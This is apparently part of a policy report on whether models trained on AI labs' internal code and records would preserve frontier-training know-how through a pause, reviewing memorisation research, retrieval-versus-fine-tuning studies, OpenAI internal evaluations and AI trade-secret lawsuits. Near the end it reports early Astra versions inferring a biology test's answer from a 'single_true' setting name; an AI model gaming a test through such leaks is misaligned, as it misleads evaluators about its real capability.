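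Morris and colleagues observed this competition in small models trained on web text. As the amount of text increased, the models memorised specific passages until they reached their capacity, then memorised less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. When there was enough text and duplicates had been removed, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never been trained on. If a trillion-parameter model behaves the same way, it will usually memorise very little of a file that appears once among 20 trillion tokens.

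### Why repetition decides what survives

A model can be exposed to the same fact many times in one pass through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a single pass through Wikipedia might expose a model a thousand times to the fact that Washington is the capital of the United States. Similarly, a function that engineers call throughout a codebase could appear thousands of times in one pass, and a lab that trains on its code's history as well as the latest version would repeat most files many times. By contrast, the reason for abandoning a particular run might appear only in one incident report and two chat messages.

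By default, a model would therefore be most likely to retain the training know-how that engineers use every day. It would be least likely to retain the rare failures, although a new team would find those the most expensive to rediscover. In SmolLM3's case, a model could easily retain how the code splits a weight matrix between two GPUs, because every training script relies on it. It would be less likely to retain that the two halves once started from the same random seed.

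A lab could deliberately make a model memorize more of its codebase by repeating the code in training. Repeating a billion-token codebase 100 times takes 100 billion tokens, or half a per cent of a 20-trillion-token run. Repeating it 1,000 times takes a trillion tokens, or 5 per cent. That is expensive, but a company that trains frontier models could afford it. The incident reports and experiment notes would be much smaller than the code, so repeating only those would take far fewer tokens. If the lab did this by continued pretraining on a finished model, it would avoid most of the competition from other text.

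The order of training also affects what a model retains. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on one set of random strings, then on another. It memorised the second set faster than the first, but by the end it had lost the first. A real training run is less extreme because its data is varied and later text has something in common with earlier text. Still, records that a lab includes early, before trillions of other tokens, are more likely to be overwritten than records it saves for the end.

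In the same study, however, larger models needed fewer repetitions. After enough practice at memorising random strings, the largest one-layer model, with only 57 million parameters, could memorise some new 100-bit strings after a single presentation. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so they may retain more from one exposure than the older estimates imply. It is hard to say how much more, because the small model had trained only on memorisation.

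### Experiment logs

Code takes little of a model's capacity to memorise because much of it is predictable. Measurements take more, since a random digit carries 3.3 bits however skilled the model is. A commit identifier, the label that the version-control program Git gives to each change, traditionally has 40 random-looking characters, which together carry 160 bits. At 1.1 bits per token, a model could store about 145 tokens of code in the same space.

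Logs of training runs are full of such numbers. If a run lasts half a million steps and the software records ten measurements at each step, each with four unpredictable digits, those digits add up to about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. About sixteen such runs would take as much room as the entire billion-token codebase. A trillion-parameter model would still have room for them, but each number appears only once, so a single pass over the logs is unlikely to store many.

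Losing most of them, such as the fourth decimal of the prediction error at step 212,407, would not matter. A new team needs to know from the log that the error jumped at a certain point, which saved copy the engineers went back to, and whether that worked. Recording this might take a few dozen bits, but next-token training does not mark those bits as important. The program adjusts the weights just as much for a surprising digit in a meaningless measurement as for one in the final learning rate.

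A lab that wanted to preserve its experience could get around this by training on written accounts of its runs instead of the raw logs. A person or a model would first have to write those accounts, and anything the writer left out as unimportant would be missing from the weights.

### Repeating long passages

Some models can reproduce very long stretches of their training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Results varied greatly between books and between models. The larger models had memorised much of a few books and hardly any of many others.

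Commercial models can also reproduce long texts they were trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its figure doesn't show how much of the book it had stored. The settings also differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. A lab extracting text from its own model could remove such refusals.

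Harry Potter is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still under copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less. Famous books are copied, excerpted and quoted across the internet, so a model's training data may include them hundreds of times. Cooper and colleagues found that models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised some of the same passages, and they suggest that a model can memorise a passage from other sources without training on the whole book. A lab's internal design document isn't quoted across the internet. In a codebase, the closest equivalent to a widely quoted passage is probably a licence notice at the top of every file, or a function that dozens of teams have copied.

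*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts passages with a few small differences from the original, and finds a lot of recall that exact matching misses. For one passage, the model had zero probability of producing the exact wording but an 86 per cent probability of producing a version within five small edits. Larger models again recalled more.

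Small recall errors are acceptable in a novel, and usually in a design document. But in a settings file, one missing zero can turn a learning rate of 0.0003 into 0.003, which may be enough to wreck a run. A small error in code may stop the program, which at least makes the error noticeable, or it may make the model worse without stopping the program, as the SmolLM3 bug did.

### Answering questions

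Someone using a model during a pause would usually ask it about a problem, since they would rarely have the opening lines of a lost document to give it. Answering a question is harder for the model than continuing a text, because it has to find the information from a different starting point.

One obstacle to retrieving what a model has stored is that it often can't recall a fact in the reverse of the order it was trained on. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts that gave a person's name followed by a description, such as the composer of a certain piece of music. The models could often give the description when asked about the person, but when asked who fitted the description, they did no better than chance. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name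 the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

Incident reports tend to name a run first and then describe what went wrong. A model trained on such a report might correctly explain what happened to run 17. But a new engineer who has never heard of run 17 would describe the symptom and ask whether anyone had seen it before, which requires recall in the reverse direction. Current models are far stronger than those of 2023 and can reason at length, so they might get around the problem by listing the runs they can recall and checking each one, but this works only if they can recall the right run.

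A fact may also need to appear in the training data in several wordings before a model can answer questions about it. In a 2023 companion to their study of capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on invented biographies, one per person and always in the same words. The model could recite the biographies, but after they taught it to answer questions about half of the people, it got only about a tenth of the questions about the other half right. When they included several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, it got nearly all of the questions right.

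The model in the first version of this experiment had stored the facts, since it could recite the text containing them, but it could not answer questions about them. Much of a lab's internal material is likewise worded in only one way. A lab usually has one report per incident, and it may repeat a setting in a hundred identical files without ever describing it in a sentence. Training on 100 copies of the same report would improve a model's recitation much more than its answers.

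A lab can fix both problems by having another model rewrite the material in many ways, including as questions and answers in both directions. AI developers already make a lot of synthetic training data, so this would be routine. But a company that trains a model on its code to help its programmers can let the model search the original files, so it has little reason to pay for perfect recall from the weights.

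Adding facts late, through fine-tuning, can also make a model less reliable. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that a model learned new facts slowly and, as it learned them, gave more wrong answers about things it had previously got right. One explanation is that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts trains a model to give confident answers that have no basis in what it has stored. So if a lab quickly fine-tuned a model on sealed-off records shortly before a pause, the model could describe failed runs fluently but get many of them wrong.

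### Verdict on retention and recall

The second premise, that the weights retain internal material, is true of content that appears repeatedly in that material. After ordinary training on a codebase, a large model would probably retain the lab's main libraries, its conventions, its usual settings and the fixes its engineers make every week. It would probably lose most incidents and decisions that someone wrote down only once. A trillion-parameter model has ample room for those too, and a lab could get most of its written records into the weights by rewriting them in many forms and repeating them at the end of training. There is no public evidence that any lab has done this.

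The third premise is that someone can get the know-how out in usable form. Judging by recall alone, that is likely for heavily repeated code and doubtful for the history of particular training runs. The know-how is also more usable if the user can check it. Users can run recalled code, and they can try a learning rate on a small model before paying to train a large one, as the K2 team did with its own candidates. But if the model outputs a claim that the lab abandoned a design because it became unstable after ten trillion tokens, a small test won't settle whether that happened, and nobody can look it up without the archive.

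## Training on internal material compared with giving a model access to it

People restarting frontier training after a pause would mostly ask a model practical questions, such as why a run had stopped improving or whether a change to the code was safe. A model with access to the relevant files could answer many of these by reading them, even if it had not been trained on them. How much would training on the files add?

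Chip designers, software companies and university researchers have directly compared training a model on internal material with giving it access to that material, mostly using small models. OpenAI has published results on its own research problems, but only for models that were given access to the files.

### Two ways to diagnose a stalled run

Suppose a model's prediction error stops falling at step 80,000 of a large training run. Two years earlier, another run at the same lab stalled because the software miscounted its steps after a restart and cut the learning rate almost to zero far too soon, and an engineer wrote a report about it.

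With retrieval, an engineer describes the new stall to a model, and the model writes a search query, perhaps "loss plateau after restart". A search program compares the query with the lab's documents, either by shared words or by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about), and adds the closest few passages to the model's input. If the old report is among them, the model can suggest checking the learning rate and cite the report. A coding agent can also open the current run's log, find the step where the learning rate dropped, and follow a link in the report to the code that fixed the problem last time.

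This depends on the search finding the report. Its author may have written that training "flatlined" and mentioned the restart only in the last paragraph. If the model's hypothesis is a problem with the data or the GPUs, it will search for reports about those and may never find this one.

To train a model on internal material, the lab starts months before a new run stalls. It collects its old reports, perhaps has another model rewrite them in several ways, and uses them for continued pretraining. It might then fine-tune the model on solved incidents, giving the symptoms as the question and the cause as the answer. Each example makes the model slightly more likely to answer "check the learning-rate schedule" when given a description of a stalled run. When the new run stalls, the model can suggest checking the schedule without searching. But it may be unable to point to any evidence, and it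 could be mixing up two incidents.

Both models still need the log of the current run, which is too recent to be in any model's weights. "The files" therefore includes both evidence about the current problem and records of the lab's past experience. A team that resumed training after a pause would always have the evidence, because its own run would produce it, but it might not have the records.

### Three comparisons on small models

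The closest published parallel to a lab training on its own engineering files comes from the chip company Nvidia. In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene, Kirby and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining Meta's open Llama 2 models on more than 20 billion tokens, mostly Nvidia's own chip designs, test code, bug reports and documentation. This took less than 1.5 per cent of the computation used in the original pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions and asked them engineers' questions about design specifications, testing and build tools. Human graders marked the answers out of 10.

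The team tested each model with and without a tool for searching the documents. Training on Nvidia's material raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 2.88 points without the tool, but by only 1.25 points with it. The search tool alone raised the model's score more than the training alone did.

Nvidia also tested a Llama 2 model five times as large that had not been trained on the company's internal material. With the search tool, it scored 7.4, the same as the smaller, internally trained model. The larger model was better at extracting the answer when the search found the right passage. The smaller model made up the difference when the search missed it, so internal training helped most in cases like the old incident report that a search fails to find.

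Nvidia had billions of tokens to train on, while a lab's incident reports might come to a few million. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) worked at about this scale in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, using 265 articles and stories (about 1.3 million tokens) as a stand-in for a small private collection. Continuing to pretrain Llama 3 8B on these texts made it slightly worse at answering questions about them. The researchers then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and write new passages about how these were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount.

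Training on the new passages raised the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent when it could not consult the original texts. Guessing would score 25 per cent. When the models could search those texts, the model without this training scored 60.4 per cent and the trained one 62.6. The rewriting therefore worked well for recalling facts from the weights, but it added only about two points when the model could read the originals.

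In another experiment, a model that could search for answers did worse after training. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, asked models about events too recent to be in their original training data. Mistral 7B, a small open model, got 48 per cent of the answers right unaided, 59 per cent after training on paraphrased news passages and 88 per cent when it could search them. With both training and search, it got 83 per cent right.

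| Test | Neither | Training only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipNeMo, 13 billion parameters (marks out of 10) | 2.3 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| *Synthetic continued pretraining* (% correct) | 39.5 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 62.6 |
| *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (% correct) | 48 | 59 | 88 | 83 |

In all three tests, search alone beat training alone, and training added much less once the model could search. But the tests favor search, because most of the questions were written from a document that contained the answer. By contrast, the reason a training run is unstable might be spread over ten reports, none of which states it. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to frontier models, which are much better at searching than the models tested but probably also retain more from training.

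### Models that diagnose incidents

Diagnosing a failed cloud service resembles diagnosing a failed training run, because in both cases engineers have a symptom, a lot of software that might be responsible, and records of earlier failures.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, gathered records of more than 40,000 incidents from Microsoft's services. They fine-tuned several of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models to produce the recorded cause or fix from an incident's title and summary. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5's wording was 45.5 per cent closer to the recorded causes, and 131.3 per cent closer to the recorded fixes, than that of models without fine-tuning. Similar wording is a weak measure, since a model can learn the phrases Microsoft's engineers use without getting better at diagnosis. But most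 of the on-call engineers who rated the suggestions gave them at least three out of five for usefulness.

A year later, in *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) tested search as an alternative to fine-tuning. They left GPT-4's weights unchanged and showed it similar past incidents alongside each new one. It beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 model by an average of 24.8 per cent across the automatic measures, and the engineers who had owned the incidents rated its answers 43.5 per cent higher for correctness. GPT-4 was already a far stronger model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of search.

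It does show that in normal times, stronger general models with access to the same records tend to overtake specially trained ones. A pause would delay those stronger models, so an advantage from internal training that would otherwise have lasted a year might last as long as the pause did.

Meta combined training with access in a system for finding the code change that caused an incident, described in the company's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024). Meta continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on internal wikis, questions and answers, and code, then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 examples built from past investigations. For each incident, a search program first cut thousands of recent code changes to a few hundred, using information such as who owned the affected code. The model then compared these changes in batches of up to 20, keeping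 the most likely causes from each batch until five were left. In tests on past incidents in the code for Meta's web services, the final five included the true cause 42 per cent of the time.

Meta credited most of this result to the fine-tuning. The candidate changes differed in every incident, and the model's input included them, so it didn't have to recall them. It learned from the old investigations roughly which kinds of change cause which kinds of trouble. This is a modest form of judgment that an archive can't supply directly, because someone still has to read the old cases and generalise from them.

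These systems also add to the evidence for the first premise, since Meta and Microsoft, like Google, have trained models on internal material. But the records were about web and cloud services, and neither company described using records of frontier training runs.

### Private codebases

Meta has also published a comparison for writing code. In *AI-Assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, Murali, Maddula and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open model on the company's code and tested it on 20,000 source files with some lines hidden. The fine-tuned model reproduced 40 to 58 per cent of the hidden lines exactly, depending on the programming language, which was 1.4 to 4.1 times the rate of a model trained only on public code.

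A large gain is unsurprising there, because the public model had no exposure to Meta's internal functions. A more useful comparison would let the public model look them up. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, using more than 160,000 C++ files from the Chinese company Tencent. They tested six code models and found that a good search method gave more accurate completions than fine-tuning. Simple word matching worked especially well, perhaps because programmers reuse function names. Combining search with fine-tuning was more accurate still, and the benefit of search held up better than that of fine-tuning as the codebase grew.

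This agrees with Nvidia's result but not with the news experiment, where training and search together did worse than search alone. The difference may come from what the training teaches. News passages contain separate facts, and a model that has already read the right passage gains little from having partly memorised it. Training on code also teaches habits, such as how a company handles errors, which apply even when the search returns nothing relevant.

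More recent evidence comes mainly from the companies that trained the models. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) collects several of their accounts. C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses, describes data with a private system that does not appear in public training text. It reported that models passed 11 per cent of its internal coding tests with retrieval alone. Frontier models with agents and tools passed about 60 per cent, but took roughly two minutes to respond. C3 AI gives this as a reason for training its own model, Narwhal.

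Both figures are for models with access to C3 AI's material, so the gap between them shows how much the quality of access matters. A single search gave poor results, while an agent that could explore and test its work did more than five times as well. Two minutes is a long wait for someone typing code, but it would hardly matter to a team whose training run had been stalled since the morning.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research services, started with light fine-tuning of existing models, which made them better at the chosen tasks and worse at others. The company then took an open Qwen model and continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens that included legal, regulatory and news text. Computing for the final run cost less than $450,000, but the company's chief technology officer put the cost of the whole two-year effort, including people and infrastructure, at about $40 million.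 The resulting model handles 5 to 10 per cent of the work in the company's legal assistant, mostly reading large batches of contracts. Other models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, handle the rest.

These companies have an interest in saying that their models are worth the money and in telling customers that private data gives them an advantage. But some of what they report goes against that interest. Thomson Reuters also trained its model to use the company's search and research systems, which suggests that training had not made searching unnecessary.

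### OpenAI's tests on its own work

Among frontier labs, OpenAI has published the most about how models do on its own research and engineering problems. It uses these problems to test how close its models are to speeding up AI development.

One of the earlier tests, OpenAI PRs, used pull requests by employees. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the testers restored an internal repository to its state before an employee's change and gave the model a written description of what the change should do. The model then edited the code, and the result had to pass every one of a set of hidden automatic tests. A version of o3 scored 44 per cent in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex, a model specialised for coding, did no better than the general GPT-5.2 it was based on.

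Before someone can write a change, someone has to work out what needs changing. OpenAI-Proof Q&A tested that earlier step with 20 real problems. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had affected the outcome of large training runs. They included unexplained drops in performance, strange training measurements and subtle bugs. The model got the code and the records of the affected runs, and had one attempt to explain the cause of each problem.

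This is the closest published test to the stalled-run example. Every model OpenAI released in 2025 solved fewer than one problem in ten, and GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The low scores now look less informative. OpenAI replaced the test in its GPT-5.6 system card because a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions. The test had only 20 problems, so each unsolvable one lowered the highest possible score by five percentage points. The employees who first solved the problems could presumably ask colleagues or rerun parts of the job, which a model in a closed container could not do.

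At the same launch, OpenAI retired Monorepo-Bench, a later test of code changes in a large internal repository, for the opposite reason: models were getting close to the maximum score. The main replacement for both was the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, made up of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In six tasks, the model being tested has to rediscover misbehaviour by an AI model, or a faulty training environment, without hints about what to look for.

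OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 78.05 per cent on this test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. This was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level that OpenAI associates with "High" capability in AI self-improvement. The GPT-5.2 addendum had defined High as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the High threshold, the first model OpenAI has released to the public to do so (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach it.

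| Date | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI PRs | 44% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI PRs | Same as GPT-5.2 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Under 10%, on a test with some impossible problems |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | 78% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's overall assessment | Reached the High threshold |

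The rows do not form a single trend, because OpenAI changed the set of bugs between the scores under 10 per cent and Astra's 78 per cent. Nobody outside the company can tell how much harder the earlier set was. Still, in September 2026 a model could find the cause of most of the sampled research bugs, which had taken experts hours or days to solve.

OpenAI's other tests involve building things. In one, the model is given reference materials and writes low-level code for chips that OpenAI designed. In another, called NanoGPT, it tries to make a small language model train faster on a single GPU. The score is the fraction of the original training time saved, and the best human solution saves about 72 per cent. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT, but OpenAI cautions that success on such a small setup does not show that a model can design and operate a pretraining run at frontier scale.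 None of these tests includes a decision like the K2 team's about how far to roll back a failing run.

### What these scores leave open

The debugging tests give the model the code and records, so they measure how well it works with access to them. A high score doesn't show whether the model's weights contain information about OpenAI, including its code. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained these models on its own repositories.

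If it did, a model might occasionally recognise a bug instead of working it out. Something similar happened in one of Astra's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI gave the model the source code of a web browser component, a description of a known flaw and the patch for it, and asked it to build an attack. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but then recalled a different one, made public the following year, and used it to complete the attack. OpenAI warned that such recall might have inflated the scores, and built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

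This sort of recall is what matters for a pause. Astra had all the files it needed for one approach, and it succeeded by using something it had learned in training and had not been given. A model trained on internal material might likewise recall an old training failure that no one had thought to search for. But the flaw Astra recalled was public, and people had probably written about it many times, unlike a failure described in a single internal report.

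Some evidence also suggests that a model with general skill can do well without private records. For a biology test, scientists wrote 156 questions about errors in 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online. An expert at the 80th percentile got 36.4 per cent right, and Astra got 48.44 per cent. Astra presumably had not trained on those procedures and applied what it knew about similar ones. Training runs at different labs also have a lot in common, and developers such as Hugging Face and the K2 team have published many details of what goes wrong in theirs.

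### The missing experiment

A lab could separate these possibilities by copying a model and continuing to pretrain the copy on the lab's internal material. It would then test both models on the same research problems, with and without access to the lab's past records. In all four cases, the model would also get the code and logs of the run it was diagnosing, as a real team would.

| | Without past records | With past records |
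|---|---|---|
| **No internal training** | A | B |
| **Internal training** | C | D |

D − B is what training adds in a lab's normal operation, when everyone can still search the records. C − A is what it adds when the records are unavailable. C − B shows whether training can replace access to the records. For Nvidia's 13-billion-parameter models, D − B was 1.25 points, C − A was 2.88 and C − B was about −0.9, so training made up for much of the lost access to documentation, but not all of it.

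Continued pretraining on any good code might make a model better at debugging, so for a fair comparison, the version without internal training should get an equal amount of training on public code. Some of the test problems should be newer than the internal training data, or the trained model could remember the answers. Others should repeat old failures, because past records help most with failures that have happened before.

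The testers would also have to check the supplied files for clues. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and was not told how many would. Some early versions of Astra inferred that there was only one, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. A code repository that still contained the eventual fix would reveal far more.

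Forty-one bugs would probably be too few for a reliable comparison. With one attempt at each bug, Astra's score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the scores from two separate sets of attempts could differ by as much as 18 points by chance. Repeated attempts at the same bugs would reduce this uncertainty, but detecting a benefit of two or three points, like the one in the multiple-choice experiment, would take hundreds of problems.

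Counting only solved bugs would also miss some of the practical value. If both versions find the cause, but one first wastes a week of computing on the wrong theory, the difference could cost a lab millions of dollars. The testers should record the time and computing each version uses, and how often it confidently gives a wrong diagnosis.

OpenAI has the bugs, records and models to run this experiment at modest cost by its standards. Other frontier labs probably could too, but none has published such an experiment.

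### Verdict on usability

The third premise requires that someone can get the know-how out of an internally trained model in usable form. For practical help with a new run, this is probably true of debugging and routine engineering. The best public models can already find the causes of most research bugs in OpenAI's sample when they have the code and logs, and a team resuming after a pause would have its own code and logs. No public test settles whether it is also true of planning and operating a run at frontier scale.

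Training on internal material may account for little of a model's know-how. In the small experiments, it added less than search did, and it added less still when the model could also search. It probably matters more when the records are gone, but nobody has measured how much more in a frontier model. If it adds little even then, a regulator worried about know-how surviving a pause would have to consider every highly capable model, including those never trained on a lab's files.

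## Whether a model holds more than a departing employee or an archive

The fourth premise compares an internally trained model with the people who leave a lab and the files the lab keeps. No lab has published such a comparison for a frontier model, but the evidence about departing employees and archives is better. Courts have looked closely at what departing AI engineers took with them, and the US government once had to recover a manufacturing process from its own incomplete records.

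### Five measures of completeness

A source of know-how can be more complete in some respects than in others. Suppose a team resuming work after a pause must choose a learning rate for a large run and wants to know what the lab used last time. It could ask a former employee, search an archive or question a model. Five things determine how much the answer helps.

1. Breadth is how much of the work the source covers. Someone who can explain the learning rate may know nothing about how the lab filtered its training data.
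2. Exact detail is the difference between "0.00022" and "a bit lower than usual".
3. Reasons explain why the team settled on that number, and what went wrong when it tried a higher one.
4. Being up to date means separating the value in the last big run from values the lab had already dropped.
5. Readiness for use is how little work remains between the answer and a working training run.

In a pause, being up to date mostly means knowing a lab's methods as of the day training stopped, because they would change much less after that. An engineer who left two years before the pause would already be behind.

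### What one engineer can carry

An engineer reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 28 years to read a billion-token codebase once. Engineers instead know their own part well and know whom to ask about the rest, but knowing whom to ask is much less useful once everyone has left.

Early employees of a small company can work on more of its technology. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, xAI's lawsuit says that Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, had access to and responsibility for parts of its entire technology stack. A company suing a former employee has a reason to make that employee sound well informed, and employees may not remember all the code they had access to. Companies also restrict access. xAI says it limited Grok's code and its data-centre specifications to a small group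 of engineers and executives.

People remember reasons best, at least for decisions they took part in. A K2 engineer could probably explain years later why the team halved the number of tokens per step, but would be much less likely to remember the results of the small tests to the second decimal place.

### What departing engineers took

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the prosecution's account in Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), over about a year from May 2022 he pasted text and diagrams from Google's documents into the notes app on his work laptop, which avoided the company's monitoring, and then exported the notes. The alleged secrets were in 105 documents. Prosecutors also said that, while still at Google, he founded a company in China and told investors he was one of ten people in the world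 who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers.

The documents covered Google's custom chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into one training system, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. This is know-how about training infrastructure, and the department's list does not include data recipes or the history of particular training runs.

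A prosecutor told the jury that Ding stole because he wanted a bigger career than his own knowledge and skill could give him. Ding's lawyer compared the documents to one piece of a complex puzzle and said their value came from the billions Google had spent on infrastructure. This was a legal argument, but it is also a reasonable point about how ready the documents were to use, since someone with a description of a network card would still have to do most of the work of building a supercomputer.

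A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported on September 1 that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company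 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Li's case also concerns files. xAI alleges that he uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account in July 2025, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports xAI's further allegation that he confessed in two meetings and a handwritten note. Li denies wrongdoing. The suit was still pending in June 2026.

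The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Judge Rita Lin signed in September, required Li to return xAI's papers and hand over his devices so that examiners could find and delete the company's files. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI for a competitor or discuss the subject with a competitor's staff. After that, he could take such a job with whatever he remembered, though his confidentiality agreement would still apply.

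xAI also sued OpenAI, and there the argument shifted from files to understanding. Lin dismissed an earlier version of the complaint in February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the next version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training techniques, which Li understood. Lin ruled in June that asking candidates about past work is routine and does not imply that OpenAI pushed him to reveal secrets. She dismissed the case for good. OpenAI had withdrawn its offer to Li, who never worked there.

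Ding copied files, and xAI says Li did too, although both could also rely on memory. The files presumably held exact details and covered areas outside their own work. But these cases are poor evidence of how much know-how engineers can carry in memory alone, because those who leave with only their memories rarely end up in court. Copying a file can leave a trace in a log, unlike remembering its contents. California courts also refuse to assume that former employees will use an old employer's secrets just because their new jobs are similar, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains.

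Two older lawsuits in Beck Reed Riden's commentary give a better idea of what files add beyond what an employee remembers. In one, Autodesk, which makes design software, alleged that a rival's program shared oddities and bugs with its own that only wholesale copying of its code could explain. Someone rewriting the program from memory would have made different mistakes.

In the other case, a former chief executive of the self-driving company WeRide and its former head of hardware allegedly copied its source code and started a competitor. Ten weeks after the head of hardware's last day, the competitor demonstrated advanced driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. The court found this persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction. The expert also said the code was useful only with the radar at the front centre of the roof, where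 the competitor had put it. If WeRide was right, experienced people with an exact copy of the code got a complex system working in weeks, partly because they also knew what hardware the code required.

### A whole team leaving together

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, and Courthouse News reports that nearly all of them went to OpenAI. xAI accused three of them of taking confidential material that together covered much of the company's work. Li allegedly had Grok's source code. Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly copied code for the computing clusters that run the model, and a finance executive allegedly took plans for expanding the data centres. OpenAI replied that, before he joined, Fraiture had deleted what he downloaded. Even if they took no files, people with those jobs would remember very different things.

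A group is also more likely than one person is to remember any particular decision. Suppose each of eight engineers has a 30 per cent chance of remembering why the lab dropped a certain design. If their memories were independent, the chance that at least one remembered would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 per cent. If five years of a pause cut each person's chance to 10 per cent, the group's chance would fall to about 57 per cent. Real memories overlap, which makes the group less reliable than this, because people who all remember a run that crashed for a week may all have forgotten a setting that never caused trouble.

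A team that stays together can correct its members' mistakes and start work as soon as it has computers. It is probably the best source for the reasons behind a lab's decisions, and it is better than a single employee in every respect except perhaps exact detail, which both recall poorly. But a pause would tend to break the team up, since engineers with no models to train may well take other jobs.

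### How an archive and a model compare

An archive can cover every team and preserve exact figures. Its version-control system also records who changed each line of code and when, which makes it the best source on what was current. Even so, a lab may have several documents that are each presented as the standard recipe, and an engineer may have changed a setting by hand on the cluster without saving the change to the repository. An archive explains the reasons for decisions only as well as people wrote them down. On its own, it is also less ready to use than a model or a departing employee, because someone has to find and understand the right files.

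A model trained on a lab's archive could cover nearly as much as the archive itself. But ordinary training favours repeated material, so the model would be good on common code but poor on numbers and reasons that appear only once.

A model may have particular trouble telling which information is current. Suppose a lab trains one on monthly copies of its codebase, and a settings file gives a learning rate of 0.0003 in the first 36 copies and 0.0002 in the last two. If nothing in the text indicates the date, the best the model can learn is to give 0.0003 a probability of about 95 per cent. The repetition that helps a model memorise a setting therefore also favours old settings over new ones. A lab could reduce the problem by adding dates to the files or training on the latest versions last.

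A model's main advantage is that people can use it immediately. It can answer questions, write code and help diagnose faults without anyone having to learn how the lab organised its files.

| Measure | One employee | Whole team | Archive alone | Internally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Low | Medium to high | High | High, if the training data covered every area |
| Exact detail | Low | Low | High | High for common code, low for rare records |
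| Reasons | High for own decisions | High, but fading | Medium | Low to medium |
| Up to date | High in own area | High | High | Low to medium |
| Readiness for use | High in own area | High | Low | High for routine work, unproven for planning a run |

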